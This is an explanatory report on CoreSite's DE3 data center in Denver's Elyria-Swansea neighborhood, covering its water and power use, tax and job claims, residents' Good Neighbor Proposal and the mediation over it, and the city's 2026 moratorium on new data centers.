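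Oldham calculated that DE3's peak water use equals that of 4,600 people at 50 gallons each per day, so its average use equals that of 2,300. But those 50 gallons are mostly indoor use, and more than 90 percent of indoor water goes down a drain and back toward the river. On an average day, DE3 loses as much water as at least 17,000 people lose through indoor use. Lawn watering is a closer comparison, since most of that water also evaporates, from the soil or through the grass.

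### Saving water or saving electricity

CoreSite argues against air cooling because it uses more electricity, which is true across the industry. Vilonen and colleagues cite Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that air-cooled chillers have a high PUE and use no water, while water-cooled chillers have a moderate PUE and use a lot of water.

Generating the extra electricity can also take water, which many gas and coal plants use for cooling. The laboratory estimated that power generation for US data centers consumed nearly 800 billion liters in 2023, or about 1.2 gallons per kilowatt-hour. That was about 12 times what the data centers used on site. Xcel's Colorado system probably uses less per kilowatt-hour, because much of the national total is evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, and wind and solar farms use almost no water.

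Air cooling would still save water overall. If it raised DE3's PUE by 0.15, a plausible amount, the building would need about 11,800 more megawatt-hours a year with the servers at half load. It would save 42 million gallons of water on site, or more than three and a half gallons for each extra kilowatt-hour. Even at the national rate, power plants would consume only a third as much water to generate the extra electricity.

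The extra electricity would cost CoreSite roughly $1 million a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour, probably several times what it will pay for the water. Water cooling is therefore cheaper for the company, and it reduces pollution from power plants and demand on the grid during heat waves. It is probably quieter too for people on Race Street. But it uses up water in a dry region, where a low price may not reflect how scarce water becomes in a drought.

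Some cooling designs use less electricity and less water. Vilonen and colleagues describe systems that pipe liquid directly to the servers and release the heat through outdoor coolers, which need water only in hot weather. These systems would be hard to require throughout a multi-tenant building because customers choose their own servers, and many standard models need cool air.

Recycled water would be a simpler improvement. Denver Water has a plant about a mile north of DE3 that treats wastewater for use by industry and parks. Using this water in the cooling towers would leave more drinking water in the reservoirs. It would not reduce evaporation, and CoreSite might have to filter the water to protect the equipment.

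## What does Denver gain from the data center?

Denver's main gain is tax revenue. DE3 will probably generate between $50 million and $90 million in sales and use taxes over 20 years, plus about $5.5 million a year in property tax. CoreSite credits DE3 with more than $200 million in sales and use taxes over that period, but the city made that estimate for all three planned buildings. The building will also provide about 20 permanent jobs and give local businesses a nearby place to keep their servers. Very little of this will go specifically to Elyria-Swansea.

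### Where the $200 million comes from

In a 2024 presentation quoted by 9News, Denver Economic Development & Opportunity, the city office that works to attract employers, described a 600,000-square-foot campus with up to $2.25 billion in investment. The office said the project and its customers could generate over $200 million in additional local tax revenue over 20 years.

In a fact sheet, CoreSite attributes the $200 million to the campus and its customers, as the city did. But on its community page, CoreSite says that the DE3 building "will" generate the whole amount. DE3 has 30 percent of the campus's planned power capacity. A proportional share would be $60 million, or $3 million a year, which is less than 0.2 percent of Denver's general fund of roughly $1.7 billion.

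Denver charges a sales tax of about 5 percent on goods sold in the city, and a use tax of about 5 percent on goods brought into the city without sales tax having been paid. A data center has no shoppers, so nearly all of this revenue comes from construction materials and the computers that customers install. Customers replace their equipment every five to ten years, according to Citizen Portal's *Denver's New Data Center Promises Energy Efficiency and Economic Growth* (2024), a machine-written summary of the August 2024 committee meeting.

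Customers who replace their computers every five years would buy four sets in 20 years, twice as many as those on a ten-year cycle. Press accounts of the city's presentation do not include its replacement schedule, but its total presumably covers one set of customers' equipment. Data Center Dynamics put DE3's development cost at more than $250 million, so three buildings at the same cost per megawatt would cost about $830 million. The other $1.4 billion in the city's figure would be the equipment. The table is based on the assumptions that the buildings are full, the tax is 5 percent and 60 percent of construction budgets goes to taxable goods.

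| Sales and use tax over 20 years | Three buildings | DE3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Customers replace equipment every ten years | $170 million | $50 million |
| Customers replace equipment every five years | $310 million | $90 million |

The city's estimate falls between the two rows and would fit a replacement cycle of about eight years. Slow leasing would reduce the revenue, while AI tenants could increase it because AI hardware generally costs more per megawatt than ordinary servers.

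It's also possible that the $2.25 billion already includes 20 years of replacements. Sales and use tax would then come to no more than about $113 million, and the rest of the $200 million would have to come from another tax, most likely property tax. *Community Questions*, CoreSite's answers to residents, gives this reading some support. It says the $200 million will help fund Denver's public schools, which depend on property tax and state aid rather than the city's sales tax. (It also lists Denver Water as a beneficiary, but customers' bills and fees fund the utility.) If the estimate does include property tax, CoreSite counts some of the money twice when it advertises $5.5 million a year "in addition".

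Denver's tax gain from the new campus depends heavily on CoreSite's customers, who would pay most of the tax in the city's estimate. The company says it has invested $470 million in its Denver data centers and headquarters over more than 20 years and generated over $5 million in tax for the city, or about one cent per dollar invested. The city's estimate for the new campus works out to almost nine cents per dollar. The two figures are compatible because the $5 million leaves out the tax customers paid.

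The $5.5 million property tax figure is believable for DE3 alone. Denver's commercial property owners pay roughly 2 percent of a property's value in tax each year, so the figure implies a value of about $275 million, close to what the building cost. More than half of the tax would go to the schools, but they would not keep all of it, because Colorado reduces a district's state aid as its local property tax revenue grows.

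### The $9 million tax break

CoreSite asked Denver to return half of the sales and use tax from building and establishing the campus, up to $9 million over 15 years. The agreement would have ended once the company received the full amount. The economic development office negotiated the deal and presented it to a council committee in August 2024, arguing that the project would "rehabilitate and activate" an abandoned industrial site.

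Council members asked why the city should subsidize a heavy user of water and power while it was trying to use both more efficiently, Government Technology reported. CoreSite withdrew its request for the subsidy before it reached the full council. CoreSite spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski said that losing the money would have "a meaningful impact on the project's finances" but that the first building would go ahead.

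Denver therefore got DE3 without subsidizing it. That is good evidence that the first building didn't need the tax break, which would have covered less than 4 percent of its cost. In May 2026, Council President Amanda Sandoval apologized to residents for not stopping the data center when the request came up, according to Cole. Rejecting the request probably wouldn't have stopped it, since CoreSite built without the tax break.

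The later buildings may depend on city support. Ruszkowski said in 2024 that CoreSite "anticipates city support will be crucial to future phases of development". If the rebate covered only construction purchases, CoreSite would have received about $4 million for DE3 and would have needed at least one more building to collect the rest. Any request the city granted for DE4 or DE5 would reduce its gain from those buildings, which account for 70 percent of the campus's capacity.

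Other local governments have been more generous. In August 2026, Douglas County's commissioners unanimously approved a rebate worth an estimated $19 million over 35 years for a data center in Parker, a suburb southeast of Denver. Melito (2026) reported in *Douglas County approves $19M tax rebate for Parker data center* that the project should create only 16 jobs. That is about $1.2 million per job, compared with $120,000 in CoreSite's proposal for the full campus. These per-job figures make both deals look worse than they are, because cities and counties want data centers mainly for the tax revenue.

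### How many people will work there?

Published job figures for the project range from 20 to 250 because they count different things.

| Jobs | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Long-term employees at DE3 |
| Up to 75 | New permanent jobs at all three buildings |
| 175 | Average number of construction workers per day, in the city's presentation |
| 250 | Construction workers at the peak |
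| More than 200 | All of CoreSite's Denver employees, including its headquarters |

In October 2025, Nevada Public Radio reported that CoreSite was promising 75 permanent jobs. The city had used that number for the whole campus, and CoreSite now tells residents it plans to hire about 20 people to run DE3. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 20 jobs for DE3's 18 MW would mean about 67 for the campus's 60 MW.

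CoreSite's Denver jobs may be good ones. The company says it pays its Denver employees more than $32.5 million a year in wages and bonuses, an average of about $160,000 each, though executives and office staff probably raise that average well above a technician's pay. It also says it has promoted 170 employees since 2022 through its training program, which is open to newcomers.

CoreSite does not appear to have published how many of the permanent or construction jobs have gone to people from GES. It held a job fair in July 2025, but attendance would not show how many people it hired. The contractors' payroll records, which normally include home addresses, could show how many construction workers came from GES. CoreSite could provide the number for the 20 permanent jobs.

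CoreSite also tells residents that each data center job "supports more than six jobs elsewhere". The same ratio appears in PwC's *Economic, Environmental, and Social Impacts of Data Centers in the United States*, where "elsewhere" means the whole US economy. It counts jobs at suppliers and jobs that depend on employees' household spending. DE3's 20 jobs might therefore support another 120, but a factory worker in Texas who assembles servers would count as one of them. CoreSite's past spending suggests that Denver's share could be small. The company says it has contracted more than $16 million of construction work to Colorado vendors, about 3 percent of the $470 million it has invested in the city. Colorado subcontractors working for out-of-state firms may have received some of the rest.

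### The unions' case

Construction employs far more people than operation, but only temporarily. If 175 people worked at the site for a year and a half, they did as much work as DE3's 20 employees will do in 13 years.

At the May 2026 hearing on the moratorium, Julian Aguilar of the electrical workers' union IBEW Local 68 told the council that the project could keep the union's members employed for a decade or more, Denver7 reported. Ten years of steady construction would require building DE4 and DE5. But DE3 alone will still need electricians from time to time, because CoreSite planned to equip it in three 6 MW phases and customers will keep changing their hardware.

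Unions have made a similar argument across Colorado. Jose Soto, a member of the Laborers' International Union, told state legislators that moratoriums "risk choking off this vital industry", according to KUNC's *In Colorado, labor and environmental groups split over data center regulations* (2026). Federal forecasters expect data centers to add about 6 percent to nonresidential construction jobs over the next decade. A University of Michigan policy brief that KUNC cites argues instead that data centers are more like infrastructure than factories or warehouses, because they need few people once they open.

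Some union representatives also warned that strict rules would drive projects to Wyoming. That is a bigger risk for large AI facilities than for buildings like DE3, which need to be near their customers. A project like DE3 could still go to a suburb such as Aurora instead of Denver, but many of the same electricians could work there.

### Do Denver businesses need servers nearby?

CoreSite argues that distant data centers can slow down everyday applications. Light travels about 125 miles per millisecond in optical fiber, so a round trip between Denver and the data centers of northern Virginia, some 1,500 miles away, takes at least 24 milliseconds. Indirect routes and network equipment can raise that to about 40 milliseconds.

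Nobody sending a text or checking a bus arrival time would notice a 40-millisecond delay, but it matters more when a program has to exchange many messages in sequence. If an office application queries its database 100 times to open one record, and each query waits for the last, the delays add up to four seconds. With a server across town, the same exchange might take a tenth of a second. Companies that keep two identical copies of their data also want a short distance between them, because the system may have to wait for both copies to update before it completes a transaction.

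DE3's link to DE1 may be more valuable than its proximity to users. Networks connect to one another at DE1, and CoreSite says its Denver sites connect more than 265 businesses, organizations, network operators and cloud providers. A tenant at DE3 could reach many of them over local fiber. The tenant's technicians could also drive to the building when a machine fails.

All of this supports building a data center in or near Denver, but not necessarily on Race Street. CoreSite would have had to find other industrial land with enough power and pay more for longer fiber lines, but moving DE3 ten miles farther away would have added about 0.16 milliseconds to a round trip, which few customers would have noticed.

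The company has also argued that its data center is efficient. According to Citizen Portal, the council heard at the 2024 committee meeting that companies' own server rooms use two to three times as much power for similar work. Some older rooms probably do use that much, so Denver could save electricity if local companies moved their servers to DE3. New computing work would not bring those savings, and the expected AI demand is mostly new.

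Other businesses have been less vocal in their support than the data center industry. The Downtown Denver Partnership, a business group, stayed neutral on the moratorium and called a pause to study the effects reasonable. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said moratoriums signal that a place is "closed for business", according to Westword's *Local governments in Colorado enact moratoriums on data centers*. He wanted local leaders to work with the industry to write reasonable rules instead.

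### What reaches Elyria-Swansea?

DE3's taxes will go to the city, the schools and other public bodies, while nearby residents will get most of its exhaust and noise. In 2025, Derek McCoy, who runs the environmental nonprofit Groundwork Denver, asked whether any of the project's earnings would support the community, Denver7 reported. CoreSite's tax estimates include no share reserved for GES.

If DE3 brings in $3 million a year in sales and use tax and $5.5 million in property tax, that is about $12 for each of Denver's roughly 730,000 residents. A family across the street gets the same benefit as one ten miles away. Low-income households may gain somewhat more because they may rely more on public services, but that would be true wherever in Denver CoreSite had built.

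The neighborhood also gave up other uses of the land. State Representative Brianna Titone told Bucket List Community News that the data center would "take away critical jobs". The concrete plant had already closed, so DE3 did not displace its workers, but an ordinary warehouse of DE3's size might employ 70 to 170 people, several times as many as DE3 will. Hamilton Nickoloff, a city council candidate, objected more broadly at the February 2026 meeting. He said data centers use a lot of power and water, "but they don't build neighborhoods", The Denver Gazette reported.

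CoreSite lists several improvements around the building, including a public plaza with lawns, benches and picnic tables, wider sidewalks, better crosswalks and 75 trees. The company also counts 2,671 shrubs in its answers to residents but more than 30,000 on its community page. The larger number may include small plants used as ground cover. The plaza and sidewalks are the most direct benefits on the list because people who live nearby will be able to use them every day. Some of the improvements were probably required, though, because Denver reviews landscaping, drainage and sidewalks before it approves any site plan.

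CoreSite also promises the surrounding neighborhood more reliable electricity and faster internet through new fiber. Part of the electrical benefit depends on the later buildings. CoreSite says that if it builds them, it will pay for its own substation and free up capacity at the two substations that will serve DE3.

CoreSite's donations are smaller. The company says it has put $50,000 into community spaces, including a game room at the Swansea Recreation Center and new computers for a Boys and Girls Club that serves more than 60 GES families. In October 2025, CoreSite and four other companies pledged another $25,000 to local groups. Together, these one-time contributions come to about $7.50 per GES resident. If Denver reserved 3 percent of DE3's expected sales and use tax for the neighborhood, GES would receive $90,000 every year.

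## What have residents asked for, and how has CoreSite answered?

Residents have asked CoreSite to sign a binding contract that would limit DE3's pollution and water use, open its records to the public and keep its servers from supporting mass surveillance. CoreSite has answered questions in writing, published some figures and entered mediation. It has not publicly agreed to cleaner generators, outside monitoring or penalties. In early December 2026, almost ten months after residents delivered their proposal, the company still said it was "exploring" an agreement.

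### The people behind the campaign

The GES Coalition, a membership organization, was active in the neighborhood long before DE3. Alfonso Espino, a lead organizer, is a lifelong Globeville resident. Oldham reported that Espino and a younger brother both have asthma, and that Espino sits on the board of the Tepeyac clinic across from the site. The clinic already had a waiting list of several weeks.

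In *The community of Denver neighbors organizing against a data center*, Espino told O'Brien that CoreSite should consider DE3's effects together with everything else the neighborhood has had to absorb, instead of "in isolation". Espino said that if officials understood data centers before residents did, it should have been obvious to them that "this is the last place" to build one.

On September 1, 2026, a committee of Inter-Neighborhood Cooperation, a citywide federation of neighborhood groups, hosted its 15th walk, which went from the GreenHouse Connection Center to DE3, less than a mile away. The walks had brought more than 450 people to Elyria-Swansea in a year, according to Bucket List Community News. Harmony Cummings, who directs the center, particularly wanted decision-makers to come, and said the September walk was the first that Councilmember Darrell Watson had joined.

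### How the opposition grew

Some of the campaign's leaders were slow to see DE3 as a threat. Robin Reichhardt, a GES Coalition board member, heard about the project in 2024 and had "a hunch about the environmental impact". Reichhardt told Bucket List Community News that the hunch had seemed less important because CoreSite was building on the site of an old concrete plant. Some residents felt they had no say. Mitzki Reyes, who lives across the street from the construction in Viña Apartments, told KNPR (2025), "it's beyond our control, right?"

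The coalition then spent months trying to get CoreSite to a public meeting. On February 13, 2026, with the meeting scheduled, residents delivered their Good Neighbor Proposal to the company. They also shared it with the mayor, the council, Denver Water and state officials. According to Oldham, 215 people living near the site had signed it. That is about 2 percent of the population of GES. The signatures are evidence of real support nearby, but they don't measure the views of the other 98 percent.

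Residents gave CoreSite until 5 p.m. on February 24, the day of the meeting, to reply in writing and name people authorized to negotiate. They also asked for technical information within 15 days and a meeting within 30 days to finalize a draft agreement.

### The February 24 town hall

Nearly 700 people came to the meeting, filling a local company's building and the space outside it. CoreSite pulled out that day, citing "some developments over the weekend" and the safety of its staff, according to The Denver Gazette. Denver7's *Data center developer skips out on Denver town hall* reported that a spokesperson said, without elaborating, that the company's leaders were worried by social media conversations about the event.

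It is hard to judge whether the fear was reasonable without seeing the posts. News accounts describe an angry but peaceful crowd, with a banner of the children's television host Mister Rogers that read "be a good neighbor". CoreSite had to decide before it knew how the evening would go, but it could still have offered to answer questions by video.

Watson moderated a panel from Xcel, Denver Water, the city planning department and the state health department. State officials said they did not know all the health and environmental effects of data centers and were studying them. The panelists could explain the rules but could not commit CoreSite to different generators or a limit on water. No one from the company was there to correct mistakes. Morey Wolfson, the former utilities commission employee, warned that the three buildings would use roughly 200 MW, as much power as the city of Boulder,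 but The Colorado Sun put the full campus at 65 to 75 MW.

The town hall did lasting damage to CoreSite's reputation in the neighborhood, and some later criticism was exaggerated. In September, Bucket List Community News wrote that the company had not commented on DE3 since its October 2025 press release, but by then CoreSite had given statements to several news outlets and posted answers to residents' questions on its website.

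### Disclosure of power, water and generator plans

CoreSite owns everything in DE3 except its tenants' servers, so it directly controls most of what residents asked for in the Good Neighbor Proposal, whose terms El Semanario published.

Residents wanted a public, regularly updated file on DE3 covering how quickly the building's power demand will grow, its water use and discharge, its generators and its emergency plans. They asked for absolute amounts, "not percent-only claims", because even a very large customer uses a small percentage of a big utility's supply. They also wanted no nondisclosure agreements, which would keep such information secret.

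CoreSite has provided some of the information residents asked for. It has published DE3's power capacity, expected average water use and the share of the cooling water that evaporates, and in June it told neighbors how it would test the generators. But these are mostly forecasts and one-time notices, and residents want records of what the building actually uses.

As the landlord, CoreSite could easily supply those records by publishing monthly totals from the building's electricity and water meters without naming tenants. A schedule of future power demand would be harder to provide because it depends on leases that customers haven't signed, and competitors could use it to see how well DE3 is selling. CoreSite could give a range for each year instead. Tenants may insist on keeping their equipment confidential for security reasons, so a complete ban on nondisclosure agreements is less realistic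 than a promise that none will cover the building's total power, water or emissions.

### Cleaner engines and air monitoring

The proposal calls for all generators, including rented or temporary ones, to meet at least the Tier 4 standard. The state permit requires DE3's engines to meet Tier 2. CoreSite told neighbors in its June construction update that it would meet federal emission standards and burn ultra-low-sulfur diesel, but federal rules already require both. It has also pointed to the generators' position near the center of the site and their short running time.

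Tenants have no part in this decision, and CoreSite may still be able to compromise. By late June it had installed only six of the 14 engines. If the other eight met Tier 4 and all 14 ran for the same number of hours, DE3's nitrogen oxide and soot emissions would each be about half what they would be with 14 Tier 2 engines. Eight engines could in principle power the whole building in an outage, although the wiring may tie each engine to particular rooms. CoreSite would probably need to change its permit, and the compromise would cost more if it has already bought the remaining engines. It could also add exhaust controls to the first six.

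Residents also asked for binding limits on how long the generators run. CoreSite could accept a testing limit below the permit's 25 hours per engine, especially if its other Denver generators really average as few as 10 hours a year. It is unlikely to accept a firm limit on emergency hours, because it promises customers 100 percent uptime. An agreement could instead require CoreSite to report every emergency run and pay into a health fund when emergency hours pass a set total.

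Under the proposal, independent monitors at the property line would measure nitrogen oxides and particles, with a public website, alerts when levels are too high, and penalties. CoreSite does not appear to have agreed to this, though it could let an outside group install the equipment. Proving where the pollution came from would be difficult because I-70 is nearby. Monitors on opposite sides of the site, combined with a public log of when each generator ran, would help distinguish DE3's exhaust from traffic pollution. Penalties would be easier to enforce if they were based on generator running time or exhaust measured at the stacks, because CoreSite could blame high readings at the property line on the highway.

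### Water and electricity costs

Residents want binding limits on water use, with penalties, and a design that uses recycled water before drinking water. They also want a monthly account of what DE3 sends to the sewer. CoreSite says it reuses water in its cooling system "whenever possible", but it has not publicly accepted a limit.

A water cap set at DE3's expected peak of 230,000 gallons a day would change almost nothing. A cap of 115,000 gallons a day on the yearly average would hold CoreSite to its own public forecast. Tenants could push DE3 over that amount by running their servers harder than expected. CoreSite would then have to sell less power, improve the cooling or pay the penalty, so it might ask for a somewhat higher cap.

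On electricity, residents want CoreSite and its tenants to pay for every grid upgrade that DE3 makes necessary, so that other customers pay "$0". They also want CoreSite to build any new substation before it adds the load that requires one. The company says it will pay for its own substation if it constructs the later buildings, which meets part of the demand. State regulators decide what other customers pay, so CoreSite can't promise that they will pay nothing, but it could promise to pay for any upgrade that Xcel identifies as necessary for the campus.

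### An independent health equity analysis

Oldham reported that organizers also wanted an independent analysis of DE3's emissions, noise, traffic, water use and emergency plans. A health equity analysis looks at who would bear a project's effects and whether those people are already sicker or poorer than others.

CoreSite does not appear to have answered this request publicly. The environmental justice summary it filed with the state on the day of the town hall describes how much pollution and poverty the neighborhood already has, but not what the data center would add, which is what residents want to know.

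CoreSite could pay for the study and hand over its engineering data even though it rents space to other companies. For the study to be independent, residents or a university would need to choose the researchers, and CoreSite would have to give up the right to edit the results. The study could inform any decision about DE4 and DE5, and also about the remaining generators if CoreSite commissioned it before installing them.

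The emergency plans are especially important for neighbors who rely on medical equipment at home. At the September gathering, a neighbor named Gilbert said that 10 percent of people in the area use oxygen equipment, ventilators or CPAP machines, which help people with sleep apnea breathe at night. Gilbert gave no source for that figure, but the concern doesn't depend on it. In a blackout, DE3's generators will power its servers, while these neighbors could lose electricity and breathe the exhaust. An agreement could address this cheaply, for example by having CoreSite provide home batteries or a powered room where people could bring their machines.

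### Safeguards against surveillance and deportation

In their proposal, residents asked for guarantees that DE3 would not support mass surveillance, "dragnet policing", deportation operations or military decision systems. They also want to know who the tenants are and what they do there, and they want a way to end contracts that break the rules. Nearly a third of Elyria-Swansea's residents were born abroad, so deportation is an immediate concern for many families. CoreSite has listed the types of customers it expects, including government, but does not appear to have responded publicly to these demands.

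As a landlord, CoreSite normally has no access to the data on its tenants' servers, and it couldn't inspect that data without destroying the security that customers pay for. Some tenants will be cloud or network companies with thousands of customers of their own. A cloud company could host a hospital's records and a police database on the same machines and move either to another state within minutes.

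CoreSite could still put conditions in its leases. Data center companies commonly have acceptable-use policies that let them act against customers who break the law or attack other networks. CoreSite could add a ban on certain kinds of work and enforce it when public contracts or court records reveal a violation. It could also decline to rent space directly to immigration enforcement agencies and their main contractors, or publish a yearly list of the government agencies in the building. These measures would be easiest to introduce now, before DE3 fills up, because the company generally can't change a signed lease until renewal.

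Even a strict lease would do little to reduce surveillance overall, since an agency could rent servers elsewhere. But it would keep CoreSite from knowingly hosting surveillance in the building across from Viña Apartments. This is probably the demand CoreSite is least likely to accept in full, because it would lose some business and might face political pressure from the agencies it turned away.

### Where do the talks stand?

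On the day of the town hall, CoreSite spokesperson Megan Ruszkowski said the company was committed to the city's "mediation process for a Good Neighbor Agreement." By April the mediation had begun, and Ruszkowski told Oldham that it could lead to "an agreement all parties accept." In late June CoreSite was still working toward an agreement, and its community page had the same message in early December. Neither side appears to have announced a deal or published a draft that both accept.

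On that page, CoreSite describes the talks as "a process our team voluntarily initiated". In April it had called the mediation "city-sponsored". Both can be true if the company asked for talks and the city arranged them. No law required CoreSite to negotiate, but residents had delivered a detailed proposal, with deadlines, before the company's first known public mention of the mediation, so they deserve at least as much credit for proposing an agreement.

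A mediator helps the parties negotiate but can't impose a result. Colorado law generally keeps what people say in mediation confidential. That lets each side explore a compromise without committing to it, but it conflicts with the residents' position that the matter "cannot be handled in private". It also means the lack of news could reflect either progress or a stalemate. The 215 signers can't all attend, but publishing drafts at agreed stages would let the wider neighborhood comment.

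### What would make an agreement enforceable?

A Good Neighbor Agreement is enforceable if a court can tell who promised what, whether they did it, and what happens if they didn't. For example, a promise to "minimize emissions" is too vague to enforce, so the agreement would need a clear limit such as "test each engine for no more than 12 hours a year." The agreement also needs reliable data and a penalty large enough to matter to a company that is spending more than $250 million on the building.

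The Colorado Air Pollution Control Division issued the generator permit to CoreSite Real Estate DE3, LLC, a separate legal entity for the building. If only that entity signs the agreement, residents may have trouble collecting penalties from the larger company. A guarantee from CoreSite itself would help, as would recording the agreement against the land so that it binds any future owner. Residents asked that third parties have the right to enforce the terms, which would let a tenant of Viña Apartments, for example, go to court even if the GES Coalition dissolved.

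Residents also asked CoreSite to fund lawyers and technical experts chosen by the residents. Without that help, the other terms could have little effect, because few volunteers can check a year of generator logs or pay for a lawsuit. Their request for "clawbacks" is less useful here, because a clawback usually recovers a public subsidy from a company that breaks its promises, and CoreSite gave up its tax break in 2024.

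The neighborhood has seen this kind of bargain before, in the I-70 settlement. The settlement paid for a health study that came out in 2025, more than a year after construction ended. The study gave residents better information about their health but did not reduce their exposure to the construction. That is a good reason to tie each promise about DE3 to a stage of the project, such as finishing the health analysis before CoreSite installs more engines.

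An agreement in Montana has lasted much longer. In 2000, three citizen groups signed a Good Neighbor Agreement with the Stillwater Mining Company, which mines platinum and palladium. The company agreed to protect local rivers beyond what the state required and to pay for independent experts to review its work. It also took steps to limit mine traffic. The agreement stayed in force after a South African firm bought the company in 2017. Stillwater was developing a second mine when it signed, so it had a reason to avoid a long dispute with its neighbors.

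State legislators considered a bill that would have given Colorado communities that kind of leverage. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB26-102* (2026) would have required developers to sign a community benefit agreement before starting a large data center in a disproportionately impacted community. The requirement would also have applied to existing data centers that became large enough through expansion. In GES, CoreSite was already building when residents delivered their proposal, and it can open DE3 without signing an agreement. The residents' remaining leverage comes mostly from CoreSite's reputation and from the permits the company still needs for DE4 and DE5.

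### Regulate, ban or close?

Opponents of DE3 agree that the city should not have allowed it, but they differ on what should happen now. Some have accepted that the building will open and want to get the most they can for the neighborhood. "But it's here, so what are we going to do for the neighborhood?" said Ana Varela, a coalition member who lives in Elyria.

In Denver7's *Denver city leaders launch data center working group*, from August 2026, Espino called for existing and new data centers to be "heavily regulated" and urged the city's new working group to address DE3 as well as future projects. Espino has also pressed the city to reject DE4 and DE5, which would be built on the same site as DE3.

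The coalition and its partners took a similar position in *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*, a letter for supporters to send to the council. They asked Denver to prohibit new large data centers in disproportionately impacted communities and require public hearings and special review for them everywhere else. They also opposed "energization" (connecting a facility to power) during the moratorium. Taken literally, that could have kept DE3 from opening until at least May 2027, but the council did not include DE3 in the moratorium it passed.

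Others want no more data centers anywhere in the city. "We don't need ventilation," one resident called out during the September walk. "We need a ban." A citywide ban would go beyond the coalition's letter and prevent wealthier neighborhoods from accepting data centers on terms that GES never got, but it wouldn't reduce DE3's exhaust or water use. Nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or ban by October 2026, according to Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026).

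Closing DE3 and reusing the building would help the people next door most but be by far the hardest option to achieve. Neither the Good Neighbor Proposal nor the coalition's letter calls for it. Denver would probably have to buy the building or give CoreSite years to recover its investment, and buying it could cost more than the city expects to collect from DE3 in sales and use tax over 20 years. The building would also be hard to reuse because CoreSite designed it for heavy electrical equipment and cooling rather than for people.

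These differences could complicate the mediation. CoreSite would presumably want something in return for agreeing to cleaner engines and penalties, and the most valuable thing the coalition could offer is a promise not to fight DE4 and DE5. Residents who want those buildings stopped would have good reason to refuse, even if the trade meant cleaner air around DE3.

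## What does Denver's moratorium stop, and what does it leave alone?

The moratorium bars Denver from accepting or processing applications for new data centers until May 21, 2027. CoreSite can still finish and open DE3, because the city had already approved it. The company can't get permits for DE4 or DE5 during the pause, but it did not expect to start them before 2030. The rules Denver writes in the meantime matter more to the neighborhood than the pause itself, and some of them could apply to DE3.

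### From announcement to vote

Mayor Mike Johnston and several council members announced the planned moratorium on February 23, 2026, the day before the town hall that CoreSite skipped. Johnston expected the work on new rules to take "several months", according to Denver7's *City of Denver announces pause on new data centers*. By early March, the plan was for a one-year pause.

Councilmember Paul Kashmann, one of the moratorium's sponsors, said "there remains distance" between his view and Mayor Johnston's, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Announces Moratorium on New Data Centers*. He also left open whether any rules would make more data centers acceptable in Denver.

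A council committee approved the bill on March 31, according to tldrgov's meeting summary, *Community Planning and Housing* (2026). *Denver council considers data center moratorium and multimillion dollar contracts* (Grigsby, 2026) reported that the bill was scheduled for introduction to the full council on April 13 and a public hearing on May 18. The council passed it unanimously after that hearing, and it took effect three days later, on May 21. The moratorium was more than four months old when Scripps News presented Denver as part of a national trend on October 7.

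Developers had nearly three months between the announcement and the start of the pause to file applications under the old rules. But the council halted the processing of applications as well as their acceptance, so an application filed in March and still under review in May would have stopped too.

### What people asked for on May 18

Close to 60 people signed up to speak. Some wanted the council to go further, including Jesus Loaiza, who said "a pause is not enough" and asked for a ban. Alessandra Chavira, a community activist, told Denver7 that the best outcome would be for the city to shut down DE3 and use the building for something that helps the neighborhood.

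Among business groups, the Downtown Denver Partnership was neutral on the bill, but the Metro Denver Economic Development Corporation opposed it. The corporation's vice president, Daniel Riley, accepted that the concerns about energy, water and community engagement were legitimate but said that a "blanket moratorium on an entire industry is not the right tool", according to The Gazette's *Denver stops new data centers for 12 months*. Kashmann answered a similar objection by saying Denver was no longer open to "unregulated businesses" that threaten residents' health.

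The electricians' union spoke to the council about a decade of work for its members. Sergio Cordova, representing Denver Pipefitters Local 208, told the council that data centers also provide long-term maintenance and retrofit work and help sustain apprenticeships. The moratorium should not affect most of that work in Denver's existing data centers, though it could delay jobs on new ones.

CoreSite did not oppose the bill outright. In February, its spokesperson told The Denver Gazette (2026) that the company looked forward to working with the city on updated rules. On the day of the vote, CoreSite said, "This moratorium is not about CoreSite." The moratorium indeed has no legal effect on DE3, but the campaign against DE3 helped bring it about, and CoreSite's two other planned buildings will have to follow whatever rules come out of it.

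Several council members who voted for the moratorium still had doubts. Flor Alvidrez said that the administration's task forces had never "worked out", but that the council could at least stop anyone from building more data centers in the meantime, according to Government Technology's *Denver City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*.

### What the ordinance covers

Denver's moratorium, Council Bill 26-0431, applies only to projects whose "proposed primary use" is a data center, according to the bill's official title as listed in tldrgov's *City Council* (2026). It halts applications for zoning permits, site development plans and amendments to them, Oladimeji reports in *Denver City Council Approves a One-year Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

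A property's primary use is its main purpose, so a hospital or a supermarket chain can still add a server room that supports its main business. The distinction matters because most of Denver's data centers occupy only part of a building. It would be harder to apply to a company that wants to fill several floors of an office tower with servers. The result could depend on whether city staff consider the whole tower or only the space the company rents.

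Oladimeji also reports that the moratorium exempts facilities that are mainly for communications or telecommunications. The exemption is probably meant to let phone and internet companies keep expanding their networks, since a modern telephone exchange is also a room full of computers. Some data centers could try to use it because networks often connect inside them, as they do at CoreSite's DE1 downtown. That would be hard to argue for DE4 and DE5, which together would have 42 MW of power for servers.

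The moratorium lasts a year or until Denver adopts rules for data centers, whichever comes first, according to Bhakta (2026) in *Denver Passes One Year Moratorium On Data Centers*. The council can extend it by passing another ordinance. The mayor's office and the three council sponsors have already agreed to extend it if necessary, according to Mile High CRE's *Denver Forming Working Group Around Data Centers*.

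Denver's roughly 50 existing data centers can keep operating. Councilmember Chris Hinds says about half of their floor space is in his central district, which includes Union Station and the Golden Triangle. That complicates Councilmember Darrell Watson's point about data centers in communities of color, though Watson was describing where developers can build new ones.

The pause also doesn't prevent a developer from negotiating with Xcel for electricity. In *Ensure the Data Center Moratorium Protects the People*, the GES Coalition and its partners called for protections to be in place before the next "approval, expansion, permit, or utility agreement". The city can withhold its own permits, but the state regulates Xcel. A developer could spend the year arranging power and designing a building, then apply for permits as soon as the pause ends.

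### Does it block DE4 and DE5?

Bhakta writes that the moratorium "blocks" CoreSite's other two buildings, while planning spokesperson Alex Foster told Axios in March that it wouldn't stop the later phases. The two accounts are compatible because CoreSite can't get the permits it needs during the pause, but the city hasn't rejected the buildings and the company can apply afterward under the new rules.

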